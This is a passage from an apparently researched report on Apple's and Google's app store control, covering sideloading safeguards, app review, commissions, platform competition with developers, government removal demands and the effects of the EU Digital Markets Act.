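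The unit Google counted matters a lot because malware makers often produce many versions of one app to avoid detection. Kotzias and colleagues found 17,466 versions of a single alternative store's app, possibly for that reason. If Google counted distinct malicious files, the ratio could be huge even if the risk to someone installing one app was modest. The same problem applies to Google's report that its on-phone scanner, Play Protect, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025.

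Google published both ratios while arguing for a rule that requires developers outside its store to register with it. It earns commission on Google Play but not on files downloaded from websites. That doesn't make the ratios false, and every independent figure points in the same direction. But the gap between 2.4 and 90 is large enough to affect which policy seems reasonable, and only Google can explain how it calculated the 90.

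### What developer verification adds

Developer verification, Google's new identity check, requires a developer to open an account, accept Google's terms and register each app's identifier with evidence of the key that signs the app. It also requires government ID and a $25 fee, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the ID if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

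On the phone, a Google system service looks up whether a verified developer has registered the app. If so, it installs as before. If not, the user needs a connected computer or the "advanced flow", which goes like this:

1. The user turns on Android's hidden developer settings and switches on the option to allow apps from unverified developers.
2. The phone asks the user to confirm that nobody is coaching them, and to enter their PIN or other screen lock.
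3. The user restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote-access session.
4. The user waits 24 hours.
5. The user comes back, confirms their identity again, and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

After that, a warning still appears for each unregistered app, but the user can tap "Install anyway". The wait happens only once. Installing from a computer avoids it (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*).

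Forsythe said the delay is meant to protect people in the middle of a scam. The scammer stays on the phone, threatens the victim with legal trouble or financial ruin, and talks them through each security warning. A day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone. This seems like a sensible approach, because warnings are least effective when someone persuasive is telling you to ignore them. But a scammer could still call back the next day. Forsythe cited an estimate that scams of all kinds cost consumers $442 billion worldwide in a year, but he gave no figure for scams that involve a sideloaded app.

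The identity check is meant to stop developers coming back under a new name after Google removes their app. The 2019 data offer some support for this. Of the 4.1 million signing keys that Kotzias and colleagues saw, 86 percent had signed no unwanted apps and 13 percent had signed only unwanted apps. If most keys are either entirely clean or entirely bad, blocking a bad one does honest users little harm. But a new key is free, so tying keys to a real person should make them harder to replace. The check would do less against criminals who buy or borrow identities, and nothing about honest developers who unknowingly include someone else's malicious code, as CamScanner's developers said had happened to them.

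F-Droid, which distributes free and open-source Android apps, doesn't accept that security is the motive for Google's developer registration requirement. In a September 2025 post, which Tesio reproduces in *F-Droid and Google's Developer Registration Decree*, it pointed out that Play Protect already scans apps from every source and disables the ones it identifies as malware. It called registration a way of "consolidating power". F-Droid also warned that it would be unable to distribute updates to existing apps, according to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*. It has no user accounts, so it can't count the people affected.

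Google's advanced flow lets users install unregistered apps, though the process is tedious, so the campaign Keep Android Open overstates the restriction when it says that Google will block every such app on every device with "no opt-out". The campaign's *Garder Android ouvert* makes a better point, that the flow runs through Google Play services, which Google can update by itself, and not through Android. Google could therefore lengthen the wait or remove the flow without releasing a new version of the operating system. People who rely on the flow have no guarantee beyond Google's word that it will remain available.

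Nobody seems to have measured an effect on malware yet, and we couldn't have learned much from the first phase, which began in four countries at the end of September 2026. Google's original plan covered any app installed on a certified device in those countries. By June 2026 Forsythe had narrowed it to seven established stores, including Google Play, and left other sources, such as the websites and messaging apps behind the 50-times figure, for the worldwide rollout in 2027. Google's progress figures so far measure registration. Pogorelec reports that registered apps account for over 99 percent of Android installs.

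The nearest thing to a test of developer identity checks is Google Play, which has required them since 2023. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* reports that Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025. The identity checks may have deterred criminals, but the decline could also be due to worse detection or to Google's other new checks. Verified developers can still do harm. In August 2025 researchers found banking trojans in a batch of 77 Google Play apps with 19 million installs, according to heise online's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025*.

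### What Apple's reviewers catch and miss

Apple publishes figures on the fraud it stops, but much of this has little to do with app review. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) covers 2025, when the company also blocked 1.1 billion attempts to create fraudulent customer accounts. Daily Tribune's *Apple rejects 2M risky apps* (2026) also lists 5.4 million stolen credit cards and 193,000 developer accounts closed over fraud concerns. Whoever handles a payment has to detect stolen cards, whether that is Apple, another store or a bank.

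The rejection figures reflect the reviewers' own work. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple says it blocked $2.2B in fraud on the App Store* lists more than 443,000 submissions rejected over privacy, over 371,000 for being spam, copycats or misleading, and more than 22,000 for hidden or undocumented functions. Stopping these is useful, but the totals don't measure how many of the apps would have hurt anyone. They also don't count the harmful apps that reviewers approved or the legitimate ones they rejected by mistake. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* criticised Apple for giving no error rate, which would show how often it turns away legitimate apps.

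Apple's figures give some idea of what reviewers miss. In 2025 the company removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review and then changed their behaviour to commit financial fraud, more than twice the number of submissions it rejected for hidden functions. The two categories aren't the same, but a check before release is clearly a weak defence against a developer who waits until after approval to misbehave. In that case, it helps to be able to remove the app later.

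In the 2021 trial between Epic and Apple, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that distributing apps through one store did make iPhones more secure, mainly by preventing social engineering. These attacks trick the user, for example with a fake bank login page, instead of breaking the software. But she also thought Apple could get much of this protection in other ways, such as reviewing apps distributed outside its store.

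Evidence from the trial was less favorable to app review. One of Apple's own anti-fraud engineers had compared it to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. Internal emails also showed the scale of XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which criminals circulated a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools. Developers who used it unknowingly built malware into their apps, Apple approved the apps, and about 128 million people downloaded them.

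About two weeks after the trial ended, the Washington Post published an analysis of the 1,000 highest-grossing apps in the App Store and judged nearly 2 percent of them to be scams, including security apps that falsely told people their phones had viruses. The market research firm Appfigures estimated that the scams had taken $48 million from customers. Apple has most reason to look at its top-grossing apps, and it was taking commission on these sales. Deciding what counts as a scam involves judgement, though, and the rate among the biggest earners may not hold for all apps.

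Outright malware in the App Store is rarer, but it happens. In February 2025 the security company Kaspersky described SparkCat, malicious code it had found in apps on both the App Store and Google Play. An infected app asked for access to the user's photos at a plausible moment, such as when they opened a support chat. It then searched the pictures for text that would unlock cryptocurrency wallets and sent what it found to the attackers. The sandbox kept the app from seeing the photos until the user agreed, but the reviewers missed what the app did with them afterward.

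### The Mac

Apple also makes the Mac, which lets people install software from anywhere. A Mac developer who doesn't use Apple's store signs the program with an Apple certificate and uploads it to be notarised, which on the Mac means an automated scan for malware. By default a Mac won't open a downloaded program that lacks this approval, but the Mac's owner can override the block.

At the Epic trial, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, testified that the Mac had a level of malware Apple found unacceptable, and that the iPhone needed stricter rules. The judge was sceptical of this testimony, which would be strong evidence for exclusivity if it were reliable. Apple collected malware data from Macs but not from iPhones, so it was unclear how Federighi could know the relative rates. Apple had also long advertised the Mac as safe.

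Even with good data, comparing the Mac and the iPhone wouldn't isolate the effect of where their software comes from, because programs from outside Apple's Mac store don't have to run in a sandbox. A malicious one can often read far more of a person's files than any iPhone app could, so a higher rate of harm on the Mac might come from the missing sandbox.

Malware has also passed notarisation. In 2020 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that Apple had notarised Shlayer, a common Mac adware program posing as an Adobe Flash update. Apple withdrew its approval, but the attackers soon had new copies notarised. Automated scans are easy to run on every program, but attackers can keep altering and resubmitting a program until it passes.

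### What each protection stops

There is decent evidence that the sandbox and the rest of the operating system help stop apps from taking data or access the user hasn't granted. In 2018, 0.18 percent of devices on Android 9, then the newest version, had a harmful app, compared with as many as 0.65 percent on older versions. Google attributed the trend to better platform security, though people with new phones may differ in other ways too. It also reported that attackers were putting more effort into planting malware on phones before sale, partly because Android's defences had become harder to break. Store review can't prevent this kind of infection.

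App review is meant to catch apps that abuse the permissions users grant them or that trick people outright. Scanning on the phone catches some of the same apps, whatever their source. Google's scanner, Play Protect, stopped 73 percent of harmful installs from outside Google Play in 2018. In 2025 Google blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps that came from sources such as browsers and messaging apps and asked for permissions fraudsters often abuse. Scanners work best against known programs or ones that behave suspiciously, so human reviewers are still better at catching a new fake banking app or a dishonest subscription.

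Exclusivity forces every app through the store's checks, so its value depends on how good those checks are and how bad the alternatives would be. Apple has cited a figure of 15 to 47 times more infections on Android than on the iPhone, but sideloading is only one difference between the two. If all the devices in Google's 2018 data had been as clean as those that used only Google Play, the share with a harmful app would have fallen from 0.45 percent to 0.08 percent, a factor of five to six. In the data from Kotzias and colleagues, removing everything outside Google Play would have removed about a third of unwanted installs. Neither reduction is close to a factor of 15, so much of the iPhone's advantage probably has other causes, perhaps tighter control of the operating system or stricter review.

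Google's figures also weaken, but don't disprove, Apple's claim that allowing sideloading endangers people who never use it. Android devices that installed apps only from Google Play had very few harmful apps, even though sideloading was available on them too. But anyone a scammer persuades to sideload is no longer counted in that group, and these are the people Apple said it was protecting. Google's 24-hour wait is an attempt to protect them while still allowing sideloading. Once the rule reaches websites, fraud figures from before and after, if Google publishes them, would show how much of the benefit of allowing only one app store a delay can provide.

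## What store control did to developers, prices and user choice

Apple and Google set the terms of their stores largely alone until courts and legislators intervened. Most developers paid no commission under those terms, and many got something valuable for free. The developers who did pay, and their customers, had more reason to complain.

### What developers gained

People hesitate to install software from small developers they haven't heard of, and a store that checks every app removes some of that worry. In comments for the Department of Commerce's 2023 study, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that without the trust that stores provide, people would stick to established software. The International Center for Law & Economics added that the stores make paying easier. Apple and Google also host apps, deliver updates and discourage piracy.

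The App Store opened in 2008 with 500 apps and had about 2.2 million in 2025. Downloads from Google Play rose from 12 billion in 2011 to 111 billion in 2021. Some of this growth came from the rapid spread of smartphones, but it would have been unlikely if the stores' terms had put off most developers.

Developers who paid commission subsidised the rest. Apple told the Department that it charged commission on fewer than 20 percent of its apps, and Google said that 97 percent of its developers paid nothing. The developer of a free bus timetable app got the same review, hosting and updates as a big games publisher.

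The Department accepted that stores have these benefits but asked whether the maker of the operating system has to run the store. A rival could offer stricter review, better privacy or a lower commission. The evidence for the benefits also came mostly from comments, some by groups that support Apple in court, and nobody estimated how much the benefits were worth.

### Commissions and the ban on mentioning other prices

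In November 2020 Apple announced that it would halve its 30 percent commission for small developers. Google later made similar cuts, including a 15 percent rate for all subscriptions.

Google told the Department that 99 percent of its developers qualified for a commission of 15 percent or less. But the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2022 that both companies' average effective rates in Britain were still between 25 and 30 percent. The figures differ because Google was counting developers, most of whom are small, while the CMA's average mainly reflects the few who sell the most. For example, if 99 developers sell $10,000 worth each and pay 15 percent, and one sells $50 million and pays 30 percent, the store keeps more than 29 percent of all the money.

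It's harder to say whether 30 percent was too much. In the Epic case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that the App Store's operating margins were over 70 percent and called them "extraordinarily high". She thought another store could probably distribute games for less. According to a court filing by American states, Google Play made $8.5 billion in gross profit on $11.2 billion of revenue in 2019. Apple and Google replied that commissions cover more than card processing, and Apple disputed Epic's estimate of its profit. Other Android stores also advertised rates of about 30 percent, as Steam does on PCs, where game makers can sell elsewhere, so the rate alone doesn't prove that Apple and Google were overcharging.

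In October 2025 Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled for Rachael Kent, an academic who had sued Apple on behalf of about 36 million users of its devices, according to Macfarlanes' *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first damages award*. TechInformed reported that the tribunal measured the overcharge against fair rates of 17.5 percent for distributing apps and 10 percent for handling payments inside them, and assumed that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to customers. On a £10 app at the full rate, Apple took £3, but £1.75 would have been fair by the tribunal's rate, so the overcharge was £1.25 and the buyer bore about 63p of it. Apple said the ruling took a "flawed view of the thriving and competitive app economy" and that it would appeal.

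It is an assumption that customers pay half of the commission. If developers had absorbed all of it, the dispute would be mainly about how companies divide their profits, but if they had passed it all on, the commission would have worked like a sales tax on iPhone owners.

Developers might have avoided the commission by sending customers to their own websites, but Apple and Google had anti-steering rules against this. Apps that sold digital goods had to use the store's payment system. Inside the app, Apple barred developers from mentioning any other way to pay, and Google barred them from linking directly to one. At a 30 percent commission, a developer has to charge about $14.30 to keep $10. If users saw the app and website prices side by side, many would pay on the website, and the store would be under pressure to lower its rate. The anti-steering rules removed most of that pressure.

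Spotify told the Department of Commerce that it adopted Apple's payment system in mid-2014 only after Apple threatened to remove its app, and that it then raised its subscription price because of the commission. Apple Music launched in June 2015 with no commission to pay and could charge Spotify's old price. In 2016 Spotify stopped selling subscriptions in its iPhone app, so new users could download the app but had to work out where to subscribe. Spotify's lead over Apple Music in 2019 suggests that many people managed it, but a little-known music service would have found it much harder to win subscribers this way.

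The rules also depended on fine distinctions. Dating apps had to use Apple's payment system, but ride-hailing apps didn't. The Dutch competition authority later got Apple to change this for dating apps in the Netherlands.

Apple could enforce its payment rules through its control of updates. Proton, which makes an encrypted email service, said that Apple blocked updates to its app in 2018, including essential security fixes, because Proton hadn't added Apple's payment system. Apple hadn't required this when it first accepted the app. If Proton's account is right, Apple left users with a less secure app to enforce a commercial rule.

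Google charged Spotify much less than most apps on Google Play. Engadget's *Spotify reportedly struck a special deal with Google* describes testimony that Spotify paid 4 percent when someone subscribed through Google's payment system and nothing when they used Spotify's own. Most apps paid 15 percent on subscriptions. Don Harrison, Google's head of partnerships, explained in court that people wouldn't buy Android phones if Spotify didn't work properly on them.

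According to Complete Music Update (2023), Google also offered deals to Epic and Netflix, but on much worse terms than Spotify's, and neither accepted. Google's lawyers tried to keep Spotify's terms secret. A developer's rate seems to have depended on how much Google needed the app, and a small music service competing with Spotify had to pay the standard rate.

### Ways round the store

Android users could install apps from elsewhere, but few did. According to Google data obtained by the CMA, 3.5 to 4 million installs came from outside Google Play in May 2021, compared with 100 to 200 million a month from Google Play.

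Some of this is convenience, but Epic and Microsoft told the Department that Google paid phone makers to make rival stores less visible. A lawsuit by 37 state attorneys general alleged that Google's staff counted more than 15 steps to sideload an app and two to get it from Google Play. Match Group didn't offer its dating apps for sideloading because it thought the process was too difficult for most people.

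iPhone developers could instead make a web app, which runs in a browser and doesn't need Apple's approval. But Apple required every iPhone browser to use WebKit, its own software for displaying web pages, so Chrome and Firefox on the iPhone were largely Apple's browser with another company's design. WebKit long lacked features that other browsers had. For example, Chrome on Android had let web apps send notifications since 2015, while a web-based email service on the iPhone couldn't alert people to new messages.

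Apple's critics on browser engines included Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which all make browsers. The Department acknowledged that Apple's engine may have had advantages in privacy or battery life. But users couldn't choose between engines, and weak web apps left more developers dependent on the App Store.

### When the store's owner becomes a competitor

Apple and Google also make their own apps. Developers say they have been "Sherlocked" when Apple copies what their product does. The word comes from Sherlock, an Apple search tool from the late 1990s that did many of the same things as an independent program called Watson. Apple told the Department that it doesn't use private data about developers' apps to compete with them. But even without such data, a developer might stop improving an app if Apple or Google is likely to give away something similar.

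Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied how Android developers responded to the threat of Google competing with them. They found 31 cases between 2007 and 2015 in which Apple released an app or feature that competed with iPhone developers. Google entered the same area in 84 percent of those cases, usually after Apple. So when Apple added something to the iPhone, developers of similar Android apps could guess that Google would probably follow.

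The researchers studied three of these moments, when Apple introduced a flashlight, a podcast app and Guided Access, which locks a phone to a single app. Google hadn't yet released its own version of any of them. The researchers compared the threatened Android apps with others in the same category, before and after Apple's release. Developers reduced innovation on the threatened apps by 5.1 percent and raised their prices by 1.8 percent. They shifted effort to other Android apps, updating their existing ones 4 percent more and introducing 3 to 10 percent more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation on the threatened apps by 7.8 percent.

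Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, studied how Google's release of Google Photos in May 2015 affected innovation in other apps. Google had not announced the app beforehand, so developers had no time to prepare. The researchers followed a random sample of Google Play apps from three months before the launch to three months after, and compared photography apps with others. They counted each major update as an innovation, using the text of the release notes to identify which updates were major.

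The published version of the study (2018), which covers 6,620 apps, estimated that Google's entry made a major update 9.6 percent more likely. The researchers considered whether developers were racing to keep up with Google, or whether the publicity around Google Photos had drawn people to photo apps in general and brought the developers more users and feedback. The data fit the second explanation better, and the effect was strongest for larger developers with a wider range of apps.

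The two studies cover different periods and products. Wen and Zhu measured the period before Google arrived, when developers had a reason to stop investing and weren't getting any extra attention. Foerderer and colleagues measured the first three months afterwards, when attention was at its height, and some developers may have given up later. A flashlight does one thing, so a free one from Google leaves an independent developer little to add, whereas a photo app can specialise in collages or portraits. The studies roughly agree that bigger developers do best, since in both they responded by innovating more. Small developers with a single simple app seem to be the most exposed.

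*Sherlocking*, a working paper by Leyden (2026), examines 23 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple released an app or built a feature into the iPhone's operating system. Leyden used a language model to find third-party apps whose descriptions resembled Apple's product, then compared the iPhone apps with similar Android ones for nine months before and after each release.

The average price of an affected app rose by $0.70, from a base of $0.81. Almost all of the increase came from free apps that began to charge, since apps that already charged barely changed their prices. Apple's built-in features, which users get automatically and can't remove, raised the average price by $1.17, while its separate apps raised it by only $0.15. User ratings also fell for the apps most like Apple's and rose for less similar ones. After Apple's entry, an affected app's number of ratings grew 1.2 percentage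 points a month faster than the trend among the Android apps would have predicted, which fits the idea that a big company's arrival draws attention to all the apps in a market.

When Leyden looked at each market separately, 68 percent of the estimates showed no statistically significant effect. Leyden takes this as evidence against a blanket ban on platforms competing with their developers. But some of these markets were so small that even a large effect would be hard to detect. The radio market, for example, had only three iPhone apps. Leyden's finding on built-in features is more useful to regulators because it suggests where they should look first.

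These studies provide little evidence on whether users were better off. An app that starts charging might also drop its advertising, which Leyden couldn't observe. Wen and Zhu point out that many apps already offered similar features, so some of the lost work may have been wasteful duplication.

### Rejections and appeals

Apple rejected 23 percent of App Store submissions in 2025. In 2024 it rejected 1.93 million of 7.77 million, or 25 percent, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). In 2022, however, Apple told the Department of Commerce that it rejected about 40 percent. Either a much larger share of submissions now passes or Apple was counting differently.

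Reviewers enforce commercial rules as well as safety rules. In 2025 Apple rejected 283,820 submissions under the business section of its guidelines, nearly twice as many as under the safety section. The business section covers both payment rules and dishonest subscriptions, so we can't tell from this figure how many rejections protected Apple's revenue.

Developers also complained that they couldn't predict the outcome of app review. Microsoft described Apple's process as "shifting and discretionary", and Proton called it "unpredictable and discriminatory". The Department found that developers got little explanation of why Apple or Google had rejected their app or approved a similar one. The maker of My Last Cigarette, an app for people giving up smoking, said it had found more than 50 look-alikes in the App Store. When it reported them, Apple often did nothing except suggest buying search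 advertising so that the real app would appear first.

These complaints come from people with a grievance, so they can't show how common the problem is. Apple could settle this by publishing how often a second reviewer disagrees with the first. Its transparency report omits that figure and counts appeals against removals and closed accounts, but not against rejections.

Few appeals to Apple succeed. Apple restored 423 apps in 2025, equal to 1.6 percent of appeals against removal. Developers also appealed 10,127 account closures, and Apple reversed 499 of them, or 5 percent.

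Since 2020, an EU regulation has also required Apple to run a formal complaints system for European developers and publish the results. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 211 complaints in the five years to July 2025. Apple changed its decision in 22 of them, or 10 percent. This is a higher success rate, but it doesn't mean that Apple was wrong 10 percent of the time, because in many of the 22 cases the developer had fixed the problem or promised to. Apple described only a few in which an investigation turned up evidence in the developer's favour. Developers also filed far more appeals against removals in 2025 alone, so those who used the complaints system probably had unusually strong cases or good lawyers.

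In January 2026 a much larger developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly broke the rules when people were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women without their consent. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, Musk's social network, from their stores. They wrote that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*).

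Apple didn't remove either app, but it acted in private. In a letter to the senators that NBC News obtained, Apple said it had reviewed updates to both apps and found that X had largely fixed its violations. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reported that Apple rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app. Apple approved a later submission, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

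Apple's control over the store therefore got an AI company to change its product within a few months, before any court had ruled. This wasn't necessarily special treatment, since EU complaint reports suggest that some less famous developers have had similar chances to fix problems. But the same review process had let in other offending apps. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, cites an investigation that found dozens of apps for making fake nude pictures in Apple's and Google's stores.

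### Governments and the store

A government that wants an app gone from every iPhone in the country has to persuade only Apple. In October 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, Apple removed HKmap.live, an app for reporting police locations, days after approving it. Chinese state media had attacked Apple for carrying the app. Apple said people had used it to target police officers, which the app's developers disputed. The website version kept working.

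In September 2021, as Russians began voting in a parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The app told people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party's candidate. According to news reports, Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees.

In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department asked it to. Apple cited a risk to the agents' safety. The senators who wrote about Grok contrasted Apple's speed in such cases with its handling of X. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* quotes their argument that the apps for tracking immigration agents hadn't created or hosted anything illegal, and that the companies had removed them "based entirely on the Administration's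 claims".

Apple reports that it removed 2,045 apps in 2025 because governments demanded it, just over 1 percent of all removals. It removes such an app only in the country that demanded it. Russia accounted for 1,213 of these removals, Vietnam for 335 and mainland China for 196. The Russian total was 7 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026).

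The count leaves out some government pressure. For the United States in 2025, Apple lists only the 39 ByteDance apps. ICEBlock isn't among them, although the Justice Department publicly took credit for its removal. Apple seems to count legal demands but not requests it grants under its own rules, and nobody outside the company knows how many there are.

More ways to install apps would make this kind of pressure less effective. Public Knowledge told the Department that sideloading can act as a "release valve for free expression". An Android owner could install a banned app from a file, while an iPhone owner could use it only if it also worked as a website. The protection is only partial, because a government can also block websites or punish people for having the app, and few people are likely to sideload something they've never seen in a store.

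## What happened when the law opened phones

Since March 2024 the European Union, American courts and Japan have each made Apple or Google give up some of their control over phones. These orders are rough natural experiments, because the rules changed in one place on a known date while phones elsewhere stayed the same. The main complication is that the companies chose how to comply. Low use of a rival store may mean that people don't want one, or that Apple made it expensive to run and awkward to install.

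### Rival stores on European iPhones

Under the DMA, Apple had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU from 7 March 2024. Developers could stay on the old terms, with a 30 percent commission and no way to sell outside the App Store, or sign new ones that let them use other stores and payment systems. The new terms lowered the commission but added a Core Technology Fee. *What Happens to App Prices when Developers Pay Lower Commission Fees?* (Choi, 2025) gives the fee as €0.50 for each first annual install above one million per app. A first annual install is the first time in a year that a user's account installs the app. Apple charged the fee wherever people got the app, including the App Store.

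Under Apple's new terms, a developer whose free app had 2 million first annual installs in the EU paid nothing for the first million and €0.50 for each of the rest. That came to €500,000 a year, even if the app earned nothing. Under the old terms, the same developer paid only the $99 membership. Apple soon exempted developers with no revenue at all and gave small companies a few years' grace, but a larger company with a popular free app still had to pay.

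Apps with high enough sales could save money under the new terms, which took 10 percentage points off the standard commission. A developer with 2 million installs needed €5 million a year in App Store sales, or €2.50 per install, to save the €500,000 it now owed. A developer earning less than that was better off staying on the old terms, which meant staying out of the rival stores. Apple also charged the stores themselves from the first install, without the free first million that apps got. AltStore PAL, a small store, at first asked its users for €1.50 a year to cover the fee.

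Several stores opened anyway, including the Epic Games Store, Aptoide, AltStore PAL, mobivention and Skich, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). Setapp Mobile, from the Ukrainian developer MacPaw, opened as a public test version in September 2024 and closed on 16 February 2026. MacPaw blamed "still-evolving and complex business terms", according to MacRumors' *MacPaw Pulls Plug on Setapp Mobile iOS Store* (2026). Apple in turn accused the Commission of being slow to approve changes Apple had proposed, according to 9to5Mac's *As Europe looks into Setapp Mobile shutdown, Apple goes on the offensive*. Verdict reported that Apple planned to put all EU developers on one set of terms by 1 January 2026, but that didn't happen until October. MacPaw therefore closed its store before the final fees were publicly known.

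Setapp Mobile's closure also hurt its users. Heise's *iPhone open only on paper* warned them to back up the data in their apps before the store shut. Anyone who hears about that has a reason to stick with Apple's store, which nobody expects to close.

The Commission's staff acknowledged that public figures on how many people use the rival stores are hard to obtain. They reported only that Epic added apps to its store every month in 2025, though fewer for iPhones than for Android, and that the number of different apps people installed through AltStore had grown. We can't tell from this what share of European iPhone owners has ever opened a rival store.

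There is better evidence on how many people gave up while trying to install a rival store. Apple doesn't allow rival stores in the App Store, so users have to download them from the stores' own websites (Apple's *Getting started as an alternative app marketplace in the European Union*) and then get through warnings and settings. Epic reported that 65 percent of the people who started installing its store didn't finish. In July 2025, after the Commission had told Apple that its process probably broke the law, an iOS update simplified the steps, and the dropout rate fell to 25 percent.

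Epic has been fighting Apple in court for years, and its figure is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. But the store and the fees changed little with the update, so the screens are the obvious explanation for so large a change. Epic still complained that the improved process had six steps.

The EU experiment has produced much less evidence about safety. When Apple revised its terms in August 2026, it warned that a criminal distributing apps from a website could operate for a long time before anyone noticed. It gave no count of such cases, and the Commission's staff gave no malware figures in their account of the new stores. Even good figures would show only what happens when users lose Apple's rules on content and business, because every app outside the App Store still goes through notarisation and runs in the sandbox. One early dispute was about content. In February 2025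 AltStore PAL began carrying a pornography app that Apple's own store would have rejected. Apple, which had notarised the app, objected publicly that it put children at risk.

Apple replaced the per-install fee on 1 October 2026 (Apple, 2026). The table compares three sets of EU terms, with the reduced rates for small developers and certain other programmes in brackets.

| | Old standard terms | Optional terms, March 2024 | Single terms, October 2026 |
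|---|---|---|---|
| App Store, with Apple's payment system | 30% (15%) | 20% (13%) | 26% (15%) |
| App Store, with another payment system | not allowed | 17% (10%) | 20% (10%) |
| Outside the App Store | not allowed | no commission | 5% |
| Fee per install | none | €0.50 above one million a year | none |

The free app with 2 million installs now owes nothing. The cost has shifted to apps with high sales, so a game with €10 million of sales outside the App Store pays €500,000. Developers inside the App Store who had accepted the 2024 terms and stayed under a million installs are worse off, because their rate has risen from 20 to 26 percent.

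Apple also let more organisations run stores, including nonprofits, universities, and companies with an accountant's audit or money from an established venture capital firm. Stores that earn less than €10 million a year can have the 5 percent waived, according to iGeeksBlog's *EU welcomes Apple’s new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees*. Epic criticised the new terms as junk fees.

### Links to cheaper offers

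The DMA also requires Apple and Google to let developers tell customers inside an app about better prices elsewhere. According to the Commission's staff, the only fee the companies may charge for this is one for first bringing the developer and the customer together.

In April 2025 the Commission decided that Apple was still breaking the rule and fined it €500 million. SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act* reports the Commission's findings that developers couldn't tell customers directly about cheaper offers and that Apple hadn't shown its restrictions were necessary and proportionate. Apple appealed and was still contesting the fine when it announced the new terms in August 2026. The Commission opened a similar case against Google in March 2024 and had not finished it two years later.

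Under its new terms, Apple allows links but takes 15 percent of what people spend after following one, or 10 percent from smaller developers. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets developers promote offers free of charge. The Commission didn't explain how the fee fits the rule when it welcomed the terms. In the statement 9to5Mac quotes, it said only that the changes followed "a close dialogue" and that it would monitor them. It hasn't formally closed the case.

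Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticised the Commission for negotiating the meaning of the law behind closed doors, as it had with Meta some months before, without hearing from the businesses that depend on the result. The objection seems fair, although the deal removed the per-install fee sooner than a court ruling would have. A formal decision with reasons would also have made clear to Google and every later gatekeeper what fee is acceptable.

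Apple kept some protections for minors. Apps in the Kids category can't link to websites for purchases, and no App Store app can do so when the user is under 13. Users under 18 must involve a parent before buying through a link or another payment system. These rules target a particular risk, and Apple can apply them without keeping other customers from outside offers.

### Choice screens and shared features

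The DMA also makes Apple and Google ask phone users to choose a default browser and search engine from a randomly ordered list. Apple's first version drew complaints, and the Commission opened an investigation on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the rule took effect. Apple then removed some steps from the process, and the Commission closed the case in April 2025 without a fine.

Small browsers did gain users. Aloha reported 250 percent more new users, Opera reported 164 percent growth in new EU users on iPhones, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. The gains at Aloha and Opera came within weeks of the first screens, so even the flawed version had some effect.

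None of these numbers is a market share. Aloha and Opera counted new users, some of whom may have since gone back to Safari. Firefox's figure is better because it counts people still using the browser, but it depends on where Firefox started. A browser that goes from 1 percent of iPhone users to 2 percent has doubled, but 98 percent still use something else. The browsers that did well also had more reason to publish their results. The Commission thinks it's too early to judge the screens, and any change in browser use will be harder to attribute to them now that people are starting to search with chatbots.

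A choice screen also doesn't guarantee a choice of browser engine. An iPhone owner in France can pick Firefox and still get Apple's engine, WebKit. Apple has dropped its rule that every iPhone browser in the EU must run on WebKit, but companies that make other engines told the Commission that technical and contractual barriers still kept them out.

Apple faces more detailed orders on interoperability. In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions, one on how Apple must handle requests from other companies and one listing nine iPhone functions that it must share with other makers' watches, headphones and similar devices. By December 2025 Apple had opened four of them: quick pairing, fuller notifications, reading and writing contactless tags, and fast direct Wi-Fi connections. The other five, including automatic audio switching and sending files to a nearby device, were due during 2026.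 Apple appealed both decisions. It also challenged the EU's decision to put the App Store and iOS under the DMA, and lost in July 2026, when the EU's General Court dismissed every action it had brought (Kitson, 2026, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*).

Naming the functions seems to have worked better than a general duty to cooperate. Between May and December 2025, Apple received 102 requests from companies seeking access to parts of the iPhone. In its March 2026 compliance report, Apple said 22 requests had led to a solution. The staff paper gives two examples of new functions. One lets other companies' apps work as alarm clocks without keeping the screen on all night, and the other lets them send emergency text messages in the background. Google had received 57 requests and met none. Android was already more open than iOS, which may mean that fewer of these requests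 were justified, but that doesn't easily explain why Google met none of them.

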